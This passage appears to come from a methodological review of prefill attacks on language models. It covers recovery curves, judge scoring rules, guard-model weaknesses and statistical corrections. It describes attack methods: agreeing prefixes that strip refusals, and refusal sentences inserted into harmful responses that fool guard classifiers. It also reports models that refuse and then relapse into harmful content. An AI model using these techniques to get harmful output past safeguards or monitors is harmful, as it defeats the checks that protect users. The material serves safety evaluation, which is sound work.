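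Whether the text opposed the model's preference had a much larger effect. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when it did, partly because a model has no reason to resist text that supports its own choice. These results suggest that the content of a prefix affects R(k) more than its style does, but the preferences tested were harmless, so the results may not carry over to harmful requests.

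Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful answers. After each response, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that. When the prefix had changed the classifier's verdict, models still called the response intentional in 25.3% of cases on average. Some models also call many of their ordinary responses unintentional, so awareness is better measured by how much less often a model calls a response intentional with a prefix than without one. This difference ranged from 74 percentage points for Qwen3-14B to −9 for Gemma-3-4B, which called prefilled responses intentional more often than its own.

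Much of this apparent awareness seems to be a reaction to harm. When Nguyen and colleagues removed an internal feature linked to refusal from six models, the difference shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six, though removing a random feature also narrowed it in some. They also trained models to disown prefilled responses. This raised the success rate of prefilling attacks on most models, by up to 28.6 points, so a model can get better at disowning harmful text afterwards while getting worse at stopping it.

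Models rarely mention inserted text unless asked. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier report by several of the researchers behind the Wang study, described the ability to detect such text as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets. In the Wang study, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned replaced messages when simply asked to continue a conversation. Some detection also relied on accidental clues. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that evaluation software had added to messages from GPT-5.2 as a sign of another author, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. Testers should therefore inspect the exact input the model receives.

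Awareness probably had little effect on the 2024 curves for small open models, since the open models in the newer study rarely reported insertions. It is a more serious concern for recent Claude models.

### Control prefixes

A control prefix changes one property of the harmful prefix and keeps the rest, so that a tester can see which property affects recovery. Nguyen and colleagues used benign prefixes as long as the harmful ones, cut from the tested model's own answers to general-knowledge questions. They scored these with the same follow-up question and did not measure recovery. The table shows how often three of the models called their responses intentional:

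| Model | No prefix | Benign prefix | Harmful prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 41.6% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 14.2% | 35.4% |

Qwen3-14B reacted to harmful text, not to insertion itself. Gemma-3-27B disowned responses most often when the prefix was benign. It may have detected the insertion, or it may have disowned the benign text because it was unrelated to the request. The control changed both harm and relevance, so it can't separate the two explanations.

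The same idea could be applied to recovery curves. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests without a prefix, 75% after 20 benign tokens and 40% after 20 harmful ones. Of the 55-point fall, 20 points would come from starting the answer with any text other than a refusal, and 35 from the text being harmful. The benign text should be relevant to the request, such as harmless background on the same topic. After unrelated text, the model might continue on that subject and never address the request, so it would neither refuse nor produce the harmful content.

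Using several sources for each request would show how much the recovery curve depends on the source. Wang and colleagues did this for their harmless questions, using four models to reword the text. Using several sources would also reduce an error in the recovery curve that the standard errors calculated earlier leave out. If R(k) varies between sources with a standard deviation of 5 points, a curve from a single source has an error of about 5 points however many requests it covers, and averaging over four independent sources would halve that error.

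To find out how much mid-sentence cuts matter, a tester could compare each fixed-length prefix with the same prefix cut back to its last complete sentence, similar to the punctuation cuts in Xu and colleagues' training data. The second version would be slightly shorter and should be plotted at its actual length.

Two further controls would be worth trying, though neither comes from these studies. The first is to shuffle the sentences of the harmful prefix, which keeps its vocabulary and most of its harmful detail but breaks the argument or sequence of steps. If the model then recovered much more often, its failure to recover would depend partly on having coherent text to continue. Shuffling individual words would be less useful, because the model could reject the result simply for being gibberish. The second control is to use a harmful answer to a different request, which is coherent but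 irrelevant. If the model recovered just as rarely as after the matching answer, harmful text on any subject would be enough to prevent a refusal. For this control, the judge would need to distinguish a refusal from a continuation of the wrong answer.

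## What counts as turning back?

The judge has to score each free-form continuation as 1 or 0. Published tests use different scoring rules, so the same continuation can count as a recovery in one test and a failure in another.

### Scoring rules in use

Searching for refusal phrases takes almost no compute, less than any other rule. *Any-Depth Alignment* lets the model continue from the prefix and searches the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". The search always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it finds only refusals that use the listed words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that 87 of 91 refusals by a Qwen2.5 model opened with the same words when the model always produced its most likely token. At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal opening, and the rest refused in different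 words. A phrase list therefore works best on models that word their refusals consistently. The search can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, such as a fraudulent email in which the sender apologises.

A second rule grades harm and ignores whether the model refused. Qi and colleagues counted only a score of 5 out of 5 as a successful attack, so a continuation that scores 4 is a failed attack even if it contains harmful material. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar five-point scale but counts every score from 3 upwards as a success. Its score for each response is the median of three grades from the same judge. Empty, truncated, garbled or unrelated responses go into a separate "unusable" class, which counts as a failed attack.

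Other tests use guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. A guard can score the continuation, but in *Any-Depth Alignment* each guard receives the request and the harmful prefix and decides whether to block the answer. The paper lists the results as refusal rates beside those of the models themselves. For 500-token prefixes on AdvBench requests, the refusal rate is 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 94.6% for the guard Llama-Guard-4-12B. The guard's figure is the share of harmful prefixes it detected. It isn't a recovery rate, because it doesn't depend on anything the tested model writes.

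### Why "57% harmful" does not mean "43% refused"

Qi and colleagues found an ASR of 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after 40 harmful tokens. The other 43% of continuations scored between 1 and 4, a range that covers much more than refusals. Here is one invented way in which 100 continuations could produce the same ASR, with score descriptions based on those of Tian and colleagues:

| Continuation | Harm score | Number |
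|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful answer | 5 | 57 |
| Harmful but incomplete answer | 4 | 8 |
| Engages with the request, no severe harm | 3 | 5 |
| General remarks that do not fulfil the request | 2 | 6 |
| Explicit refusal | 1 | 16 |
| Broken or off-topic text | unusable | 8 |

Counting only scores of 5 as successful attacks gives an ASR of 57%, while counting scores of 3 and above gives 70%. Only 16% of the continuations are explicit refusals. The recovery rate is 22% if general remarks also count, since they withhold the harmful content. Subtracting the 57% ASR from 100% would give a recovery rate of 43%, almost twice as high.

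Broken text is a particular problem with long prefixes, after which a small model may start to repeat itself or become incoherent. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) has its judge treat incoherent, repetitive and nonsensical answers as safe, along with refusals. That is reasonable for measuring whether anyone receives harmful content, but on a recovery curve, a model that produced more broken text as k increased would seem to recover more often.

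Asking the judge two separate questions avoids this. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which tests how rewording and switching language affect safety, the judge decides whether a response declines or deflects, and whether it contains operationally useful harmful content. A "no" to both identifies vague or broken text, and a "yes" to both identifies a partial or temporary refusal. A human annotator labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement on refusal had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

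An ASR may also combine several attempts. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) counts a type of prefix as successful on a request if any of five variants succeeds. If each variant had an independent 30% chance of success, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This is the right calculation for an attacker who can keep trying. Subtracting the result from 100% gives the chance that the model withstands all five attempts, which in this example is 17%, much lower than its 70% recovery rate on a single attempt.

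### Hard cases

A model may say that something is dangerous or illegal and then explain how to do it. A phrase list is likely to count this as a recovery if the warning contains a listed phrase. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of over 7 million responses, rejects rule-based classifiers partly for this reason and partly because they handle indirect refusals and partial help badly. The scoring guide in *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusal in African languages, counts a response as harmful assistance if it meaningfully facilitates harm, even if it includes a disclaimer or a partial refusal. Under the definition used here, a response with a warning counts as a recovery only if the model also withholds the harmful content.

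In a **silent deflection**, the model drops the harmful answer without announcing it, for example by turning to safety advice or a legal alternative. This counts as a recovery because the model withholds the harmful content, but a list of refusal phrases would miss it. Models trained to redirect people would then appear to recover less often than models trained to apologise. The judge still has to distinguish deflection from aimless drift, which is easier when the new text responds to the request in some harmless way.

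Whether a late refusal counts depends on how much of the output is scored. The scoring window is 32 tokens in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues and 50 in *Any-Depth Alignment*, while Struppek and colleagues let models write up to 4,096. A refusal that starts at token 60 would count only in the last of these. Short windows are especially likely to miss refusals when the prefix stops mid-sentence. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when requests break off mid-sentence, harmful content typically comes before the end of the sentence and refusals come after it. A long window captures these refusals, but it scores a model that stops after one more clause the same as one that apologises after giving full instructions.

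A judge that reads the whole answer may count the tester's harmful prefix against the model. Under a rule like the one in *AfriGuard*, a sufficiently harmful prefix would make every answer count as harmful, and the measured recovery rate would be zero even if the model always refused immediately. Struppek and colleagues avoid this by showing their two judges only the request and the newly generated text. But hiding the prefix can make a harmful continuation look innocent, because a few words that complete a dangerous list may mean little without the list. A tester could instead show the judge the full answer, mark where the model's own text begins, and ask for a verdict on that part alone.

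### Refusals that do not last

A model can also refuse and then return to the harmful answer. Tian and colleagues documented a severe case of refusal followed by harm, although they used ordinary requests without a harmful prefix. They fine-tuned a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 300 harmful coding examples. They then gave it 110 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, and grouped them by how likely the model was to open with a refusal:

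| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Began with a refusal, then produced harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76.5%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (68.8%) |

The 90% figure comes from only ten requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The apparent fall from one band to the next could therefore be due to chance. The overall result is much more certain because it draws on 110 responses, 83 of which began by refusing and then gave harmful content. A search for refusal phrases near the start of these responses would have classed most or all of them as safe.

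The fine-tuning had deliberately damaged this model's safety training, so intact chat models probably relapse far less often. Even so, the experiment shows that a refusal phrase and a completed refusal are different events. The rate of lasting recovery is a product:

R(k) = P(the model starts to refuse) × P(the refusal lasts, given that it starts)

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) measures both factors in off-topic rather than harmful text. Activation steering changes a model's internal state during generation, and here it pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of these off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model started to correct itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. With steering still active, it started in only 2% to 3%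 of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Both factors can therefore change, and a test that stops at the first sign of correction measures only one of them.

To measure whether a refusal lasts, the tester has to let the model continue well beyond it. A judge given only the first 50 tokens can't detect a relapse at token 80.

### Judges that trust a refusal phrase

Replacing the phrase list with a trained classifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier may have learned to rely on the same phrases. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models from six families. They added a one-sentence refusal to the start, middle or end of responses that human-checked benchmarks label harmful, leaving the harmful text unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and recorded how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from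 harmful to harmless.

These are the results for five of the guards on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest:

| Guard model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard originally detected 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the added refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Control sentences without a refusal, such as a fact about geography, reversed its verdict on only 0.7% of responses. A bare apology at the start changed WildGuard's verdict on 7.1% of responses, and extending the apology to a full refusal raised this to 37.7%.

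Feng and colleagues trace the weakness to the guards' training data. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled harmless. In the data behind GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard trained on such data has almost no examples of responses that refuse and still do harm. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses were much less affected, with rates of 5.6% and 4.9% at the start of a response, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% for control sentences. This fits the explanation but can't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways.

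In a recovery test, a harmful response with a refusal inserted at the start resembles a relapse, and one with a refusal inserted at the end resembles a late correction. On a second benchmark, a refusal at the end changed Llama Guard 3 1B's verdict on 39.1% of harmful responses. Guards with this weakness would inflate R(k) in the cases that are already hardest to score. However, the inserted sentences are artificial, and a real relapse might include a transition that makes the harm easier or harder to notice.

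General-purpose language models have a similar bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 of them as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Panels of judges were more robust, but even the best remained sensitive to the wording.

The measured recovery rate also depends on how a tester combines judges. Struppek and colleagues use Qwen3Guard 8B and a second guard, and keep the lower of the two harm scores. This gives a cautious estimate of attack success, but it would give a generous estimate of recovery, because a harmful continuation would count as safe if a refusal phrase misled either judge.

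High agreement between judges is weaker evidence of reliability when harmful responses are rare, because judges will often agree by chance. Harmful responses were rare in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, where two judges agreed on 95.2% of verdicts about harmful content but kappa was only 0.67. Together, these figures imply about 85% agreement by chance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges often disagreed about the same output. The judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A recovery curve for one kind of harm may therefore be more trustworthy than a curve for another.

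Some judges give no verdict. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard*, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the researchers had told the models to act as judges. If a tester drops such cases, the average may leave out the most harmful continuations.

### How judge errors distort a low recovery rate

Let θ be the true recovery rate. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of real recoveries that it detects, and its false-positive rate f is the share of other continuations that it wrongly counts as recoveries. The rate it reports is

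p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the model recovers on 5% of requests, and the judge misses 20% of recoveries and wrongly flags 3% of everything else. The real recoveries contribute 0.8 × 5% = 4%, and the false ones contribute 3% × 95% = 2.85%. The reported rate is 6.85%, or about 6.9%. The same judge would distort other recovery rates as follows:

| True recovery rate | Reported rate | Share of reported recoveries that are false |
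|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 13% |
| 50% | 41.5% | 4% |
| 90% | 72.3% | 0.4% |

The error is largest in percentage points when the true rate is 90%, but a reader would still conclude that the model usually recovers. When the true rate is low, the error can change the conclusion. A model that never recovers appears to recover 3% of the time, so a true curve that fell to zero would seem to level off at 3%. If the true rate halved from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%.

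If s and f are available, the tester can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, (6.85 − 3) / (80 − 3) gives the true rate of 5%.

The tester has to estimate s and f from hand-labelled continuations, and a small error in f matters a lot when recovery is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to judge whether comments from different reviewers of a paper are similar. The model wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, which is close to the one in the recovery example. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. If f were 1% in the recovery example, the reported 6.85% would be corrected to about 7.4%. If f were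 9%, the corrected rate would be negative, and the study would clip it to zero. So about a hundred labelled non-recoveries aren't enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 5% from none at all.

Published agreement figures can hide this problem. The judges in *When Safety Speaks a Language* matched human labels about 94% of the time, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. At that level of agreement, they could have misclassified up to 12% of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones, or the reverse.

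Correction also increases the random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows in proportion to 1/(s − f)². For 330 requests and a reported rate of 6.85%, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, not counting uncertainty in s and f.

The same paper warns against applying one correction to several models when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models both recover half the time, but one uses stock refusals, of which the judge detects 95%, and the other uses varied wording, of which it detects 60%. With f at 3%, the reported rates are 49% and 31.5%. Correcting both with an average sensitivity of 80% gives 60% and 37%, which widens the gap even though the true rates are equal. Error rates could also vary with prefix length if longer prefixes lead to more mixed or broken answers, so the tester should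 label some continuations at every k.

A judge with low sensitivity causes a different problem because it misses many of the cases it should count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that detected only about a fifth of the defects in agents that handle transactions. A reported rate of 10% from such a judge could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%, and a reported rate of zero is almost uninformative without independent human labels. A phrase list could be just as insensitive for a model that mostly deflects without explicitly refusing.

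### Scoring by time to refusal

A single recovery rate doesn't show how much more harmful text the model writes before it stops. To show this, let S(t) be the share of continuations that have not recovered after t further tokens. S(t) starts at 100% and falls as continuations recover. The recovery rate for a scoring window of w tokens is 1 − S(w). Each prefix length has its own S(t).

The next table gives invented values for two models after the same prefix:

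| Further tokens t | Model A, not yet recovered | Model B, not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 41% | 85% |
| 30 | 40% | 70% |
| 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 200 | 40% | 10% |

Model A either refuses almost at once or not at all, while model B usually refuses, but late. If a refusal must come within 20 tokens to count as recovery, model A recovers 59% of the time and model B 15%. With a 50-token window, both recover 60% of the time. With a 200-token window, model A is still at 60%, but model B reaches 90%. No single window gives the right ranking, because the models fail in different ways.

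The area under S(t) is the average number of tokens the model writes before it recovers, up to the chosen limit. With linear interpolation between the points in the table, the area over the first 50 tokens is about 24 for model A and 38 for model B. A test with a 50-token window would rate them equally. In Xu and colleagues' training data, an earlier correction always ranks above a later one. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* uses a related measure, refusal distance, for how late a refusal comes.

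If a continuation ends without a refusal, the model has failed for every later t. If the token limit cuts the continuation off, the model might still have refused later, so S(t) is unknown beyond the limit. The simplest rule for temporary refusals is to date recovery from the start of the first refusal that lasts until the end of the answer, so the judge can assign the time only after reading the whole continuation.

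### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a recovery curve, and compare it with another, only if the report gives:

- the judge's exact version and full instructions, or the complete phrase list, and whether the judge saw the prefix;
- the scoring window, the limit on new tokens, and the number of continuations that reached the limit;
- separate shares for lasting refusals, deflections, temporary refusals, harmful answers, and broken or off-topic text at each k;
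- the number of cases in which the judge gave no verdict, and how the tester counted them;
- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate against human labels, with the number of labels at each k;
- both the raw and the corrected rates, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and the study of AI reviewers show how to calculate;
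- S(t) for at least one short and one long prefix.

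## What shapes do the curves take, and why do they flatten?

Most published recovery curves for unmodified chat models fall steeply within the first 25 tokens and then change little. For a few models the drop comes later, some curves level off well above zero, and in some tests recovery becomes more common again as the prefix grows. A flat stretch can come from the model, the requests, the judge, or the harmful answers that supply the prefixes, so it is easy to misread.

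### Immediate collapse

A few words at the start of an answer are often enough to remove most refusals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) started the answers of six open models with the same short phrase of agreement. Kwon took the requests from AdvBench and used a phrase list to detect refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate without a prefix | Refusal rate with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
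| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% |

The phrase contains no harmful detail, so the prefix doesn't need any for these models to stop refusing. Kwon also checked the answers in which Qwen2.5 1.5B did not refuse and found that 94% were coherent harmful text, so few were deflections or nonsense.

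The largest model in each of the Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families kept the most refusals. That may not be a general effect of size, since Qwen2 72B recovered much less often than Qwen2 7B in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Wording also matters at this length. Kwon tried six agreeing openings, and the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37%, with most at 7% or less.

### The sweep to 2,500 tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* extended the test to much longer prefixes. It covered nine open models, from Gemma 2 2B to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on four benchmarks: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Without a prefix, the models refused almost every AdvBench request, but after 25 harmful tokens most of them, including gpt-oss, refused less than 10%.

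Beyond that point the rates could not fall much further. After a 500-token prefix, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, 1.3% of HEx-PHI requests, and none on the other two benchmarks. The paper describes the same pattern for the unmodified open models in general, with refusal near zero as the prefix grows to 2,500 tokens.

The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and *Any-Depth Alignment* calls a strong, deeply aligned model, fell more slowly. It was still below 25% on AdvBench with a 100-token prefix, and between 0% and 15% across the four benchmarks with longer prefixes. Its safety training therefore reached further into the answer than that of most open models, but only by tens of tokens in answers that run to thousands. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on Anthropic's newest models, which reject prefilled answers.

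Claude's low rates could mean that the phrase list missed its refusals, but another result in the same paper makes this less likely. When the researchers started a new assistant turn after the harmful text, by inserting an assistant header mid-answer, Claude's measured refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every prefix length. The scoring method could therefore detect Claude's refusals at the start of a turn. It might still miss refusals that Claude words differently mid-answer, or that start after the 50-token scoring window.

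*Beyond Surface Alignment* ran a smaller length experiment on 100 requests drawn at random from AdvBench. The ASR rose markedly as the harmful prefix lengthened. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval around a measured rate of 50% is about ±10 percentage points, so the experiment can establish a large rise but not the length at which the rise ends.

### Plateaus above zero

The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat levels off near 57% in the data from Qi and colleagues, and Llama3-Instruct 8B recovered about 96% of the time at every length up to 80 tokens in C2-Eval. These plateaus are far from the near-zero rates in the deep sweep, which also included Llama-2-7B-Chat.

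The test set-up accounts for some of the difference. In the main experiments of *Beyond Surface Alignment*, prefilling attacks on requests from three benchmarks succeeded 17.5% of the time for Gemma 7B, 30.1% for Llama 2 7B, 86.8% for Llama 3 8B and 95.8% for Mistral 7B. The Llama 3 result is hard to reconcile with a 96% recovery rate for the same model unless the tests measure different things. C2-Eval uses other requests and checks only for a correction within 32 tokens, so a response that includes a correction and then continues with the harmful content could pass C2-Eval and still count as a successful attack on another test.

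Some apparent plateaus also cover only a short range of prefix lengths. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with prefixes of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens, before and after a new form of safety training. The training cut the average ASR across all models and lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%. For three of the models, the ASR after training was at or below 5.5% at every length, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. The three flat curves are encouraging, but they end at 25 tokens, where Claude Sonnet 4's decline may only have been starting.

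### Curves that turn upwards

In a few tests, a longer prefix makes recovery more likely. Xu and colleagues found this for two models, although much of the increase in recovery came from corrections made after a complete harmful answer.

*sudoLLM* (2025), which trains models to answer some users and refuse others, reports a similar reversal. Its attack uses the first k tokens of a non-refusing answer as a prefix for a user who should get a refusal. For one version of GPT-4o, the ASR was highest at 25 tokens and lower at longer lengths. Most of the other results were consistent with such a peak, which earlier work had also placed near 25 tokens. The paper calls the pattern a "U-shape", which fits the recovery curve because the ASR rises and then falls.

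The deep sweep shows no such recovery at longer lengths. One possible reason is that models trained to distinguish between users behave differently from ordinary chat models. Another is that a long prefix taken from a fairly short answer leaves the model with little harmful text to add.

### Why a curve stops changing

Saturation is the range of k in which a longer prefix no longer changes the measured rate. It has at least five possible causes, with very different implications for safety.

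**A recovery rate can't fall below zero**, so once Gemma 2 9B refuses only 0% to 1% of requests, longer prefixes can't reveal any further weakness. Even if a model recovers on none of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, its true recovery rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The starting level matters for the same reason. In Kwon's test, SmolLM2 lost all of its refusals, while Qwen2.5 7B kept about a quarter. Yet SmolLM2's drop was smaller in percentage points (63 versus 74) because it started from a lower refusal rate. Dividing R(k) by R(0) removes this distortion, provided that R(0) isn't close to zero.

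Qi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response gets the top harm score. Some requests may seldom reach that score even if the model never refuses, because it lacks the knowledge or writes something too vague. The ASR then levels off below 100%, and the remaining failures look like recovery.

Two of their other results suggest how large this effect could be for Llama 2 7B. The pretrained model gave answers that scored 5 on 68.6% of the requests, and the chat model reached 88.9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. If 68.6% is the highest ASR possible on this test, true recoveries can account for at most about 12% of requests, which is the gap between that limit and the plateau at 57.0%. If the limit is 88.9%, they can account for at most about 32%. Both figures are well below the 43% that a reader would get by subtracting the plateau ASR from 100%. Both limits come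 from tests without a harmful prefix, so a better check would be to prefill the pretrained model with the same prefixes and see where its curve levels off.

**A mixture of easy and hard requests.** Suppose that for half of the requests, each extra token removes 30% of the model's remaining chance of recovery. For another 30% of requests, each token removes only 2%, and on the last 20% the model always recovers. The average is

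R(k) = 0.5 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.3 × 0.98ᵏ + 0.2

This curve falls from 100% to 46% in the first ten tokens, then more slowly to 40% at 20 tokens, 33% at 40, 24% at 100 and 20% at 400. It flattens because short prefixes are enough to prevent refusal on some requests, and the remaining requests take longer prefixes, so the shape comes from combining requests and doesn't appear in any individual request's curve.

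Kwon has some evidence that requests do differ in this way. Under a weaker opening, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. Kwon scored each request with a classifier that estimates its harmfulness from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% of the time, or 72% with the classifier's best layer. Request length and the number of alarming keywords predicted the outcome no better than chance. Kwon reasonably calls this moderate evidence, since the 63% is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and choosing the best layer may inflate the 72%.

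Sampling 20 continuations per prefix would show whether a 40% average recovery rate comes from a mixture of requests that almost always recover and requests that almost never do. In such a mixture, most requests would show nearly 0 or nearly 20 recoveries. If each request had the same 40% chance, most would show about 8.

The judge's false positives can also keep a curve above zero. The phrase list used as the judge in the deep sweep seems to produce few of them, at least for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's measured rates include any false positives, so, sampling error aside, false positives can't exceed 0.4% on AdvBench or 1.3% on HEx-PHI. The false positive rate could be higher for Claude Sonnet 4, since up to 15% of its continuations contained a listed phrase. Someone would need to read those continuations to find out how many were real refusals.

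**Long prefixes already contain most of the answer.** A 25-token prefix is 0.7% of the median AdvBench answer in the deep sweep and a 500-token prefix is 14%, but a 2,500-token prefix is 69%. For the shortest quarter of the StrongREJECT answers, a 2,500-token prefix is at least 85% of the answer. A refusal after 2,500 tokens withholds relatively little, and a judge who sees only the continuation may rate it less harmful simply because most of the harmful content came earlier.

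When an answer is short, a long prefix supplies most of it. In C2-Eval, the longest prefix would leave only 10 tokens of a 90-token answer. A model that has just finished such an answer may well add a warning, which would help explain the late corrections that Xu and colleagues observed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* takes its prefixes from the compliant target texts that HarmBench supplies for automated attacks. If one of those texts has only 18 tokens, its 20- and 25-token prefixes are identical, so its curve has to be flat between those lengths. Plotting recovery against the share of the answer already supplied, as well as against k, would reveal both problems.

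### Fitting a curve to the Llama 2 results

A simple formula describes the four attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent:

ASR(k) ≈ 57.2 × (1 − exp(−k/3.75))

In the formula, the rate starts at zero and approaches a limit of 57.2%. Each additional token closes about 23% of the remaining gap, so the rate reaches half its limit after 2.6 tokens.

The table compares it with the measurements, and with a second formula that adds a much slower rise:

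ASR(k) ≈ 56 × (1 − exp(−k/3.75)) + 44 × (1 − exp(−k/1000))

| k | Measured ASR | Formula with a limit of 57.2% | Formula with a slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 56.9% | 56.6% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| 500 | not tested | 57.2% | 73.3% |
| 2,500 | not tested | 57.2% | 96.4% |

Within the tested range, both formulas stay within 2 points of every measurement, less than the standard error of about 2.7 points. They differ in what happens at longer prefixes. Under one, more than 40% of requests never lead to a top harm score however long the prefix, while under the other, which rises slowly, almost all of them eventually do. The slow-rise formula is hypothetical, chosen to show what the data allow. It agrees better with the near-zero refusal rates in the deep sweep, although that test used different prefixes and a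 different judge.

The measurements provide equally little information about prefixes shorter than five tokens, where three quarters of the rise takes place. The first formula gives an ASR of 13% after one token. Another two-parameter formula, 60 × k/(k + 2.13), gives 19%, though it also stays within about 2 points of all four measurements.

A good exponential fit doesn't establish a mechanism. The curve would be exponential if each extra token eliminated the same share of the remaining refusals, but four averages can't distinguish that process from a mixture of requests that each fail abruptly at a different length. Fitting two parameters to four points also leaves very little data to test the formula. The formula is a useful summary of the range from 5 to 40 tokens but shouldn't be extended beyond it.

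### Reducing a curve to one number

Papers that compare many models usually need a single figure for each curve. There are four obvious candidates:

- the recovery rate at a fixed length, such as R(25);
- the half-recovery length, which is the smallest k at which R(k) has fallen to half of R(0);
- the area under the curve up to a maximum length K, divided by K, which is the average recovery rate over that range;
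- the tail level, which is the average of R(k) over the longest prefixes tested.

The ranking of the same models can depend on how their curves are compared. Suppose three invented models all refuse every request when there is no prefix. The first model's refusal rate falls quickly, with R(k) = exp(−k/5). The second's falls slowly, with R(k) = exp(−k/50). The third's falls as quickly as the first's but levels off at 30%, with R(k) = 0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−k/5).

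| Summary | Early collapse | Slow decline | Plateau at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(25) | 0.7% | 60.7% | 30.5% |
| R(500) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Half-recovery length | 3.5 tokens | 34.7 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| Average recovery up to 100 tokens | 5.0% | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| Average recovery up to 2,500 tokens | 0.2% | 2.0% | 30.1% |

At 500 tokens, the first two models are indistinguishable, although one of them resists prefixes ten times as long. Averaging up to 2,500 tokens also nearly hides the difference, because the curves are flat over most of that range. Whether the slow decline or the plateau scores higher depends on the choice of K. An average recovery rate means little unless the paper also gives the range of prefix lengths it covers.

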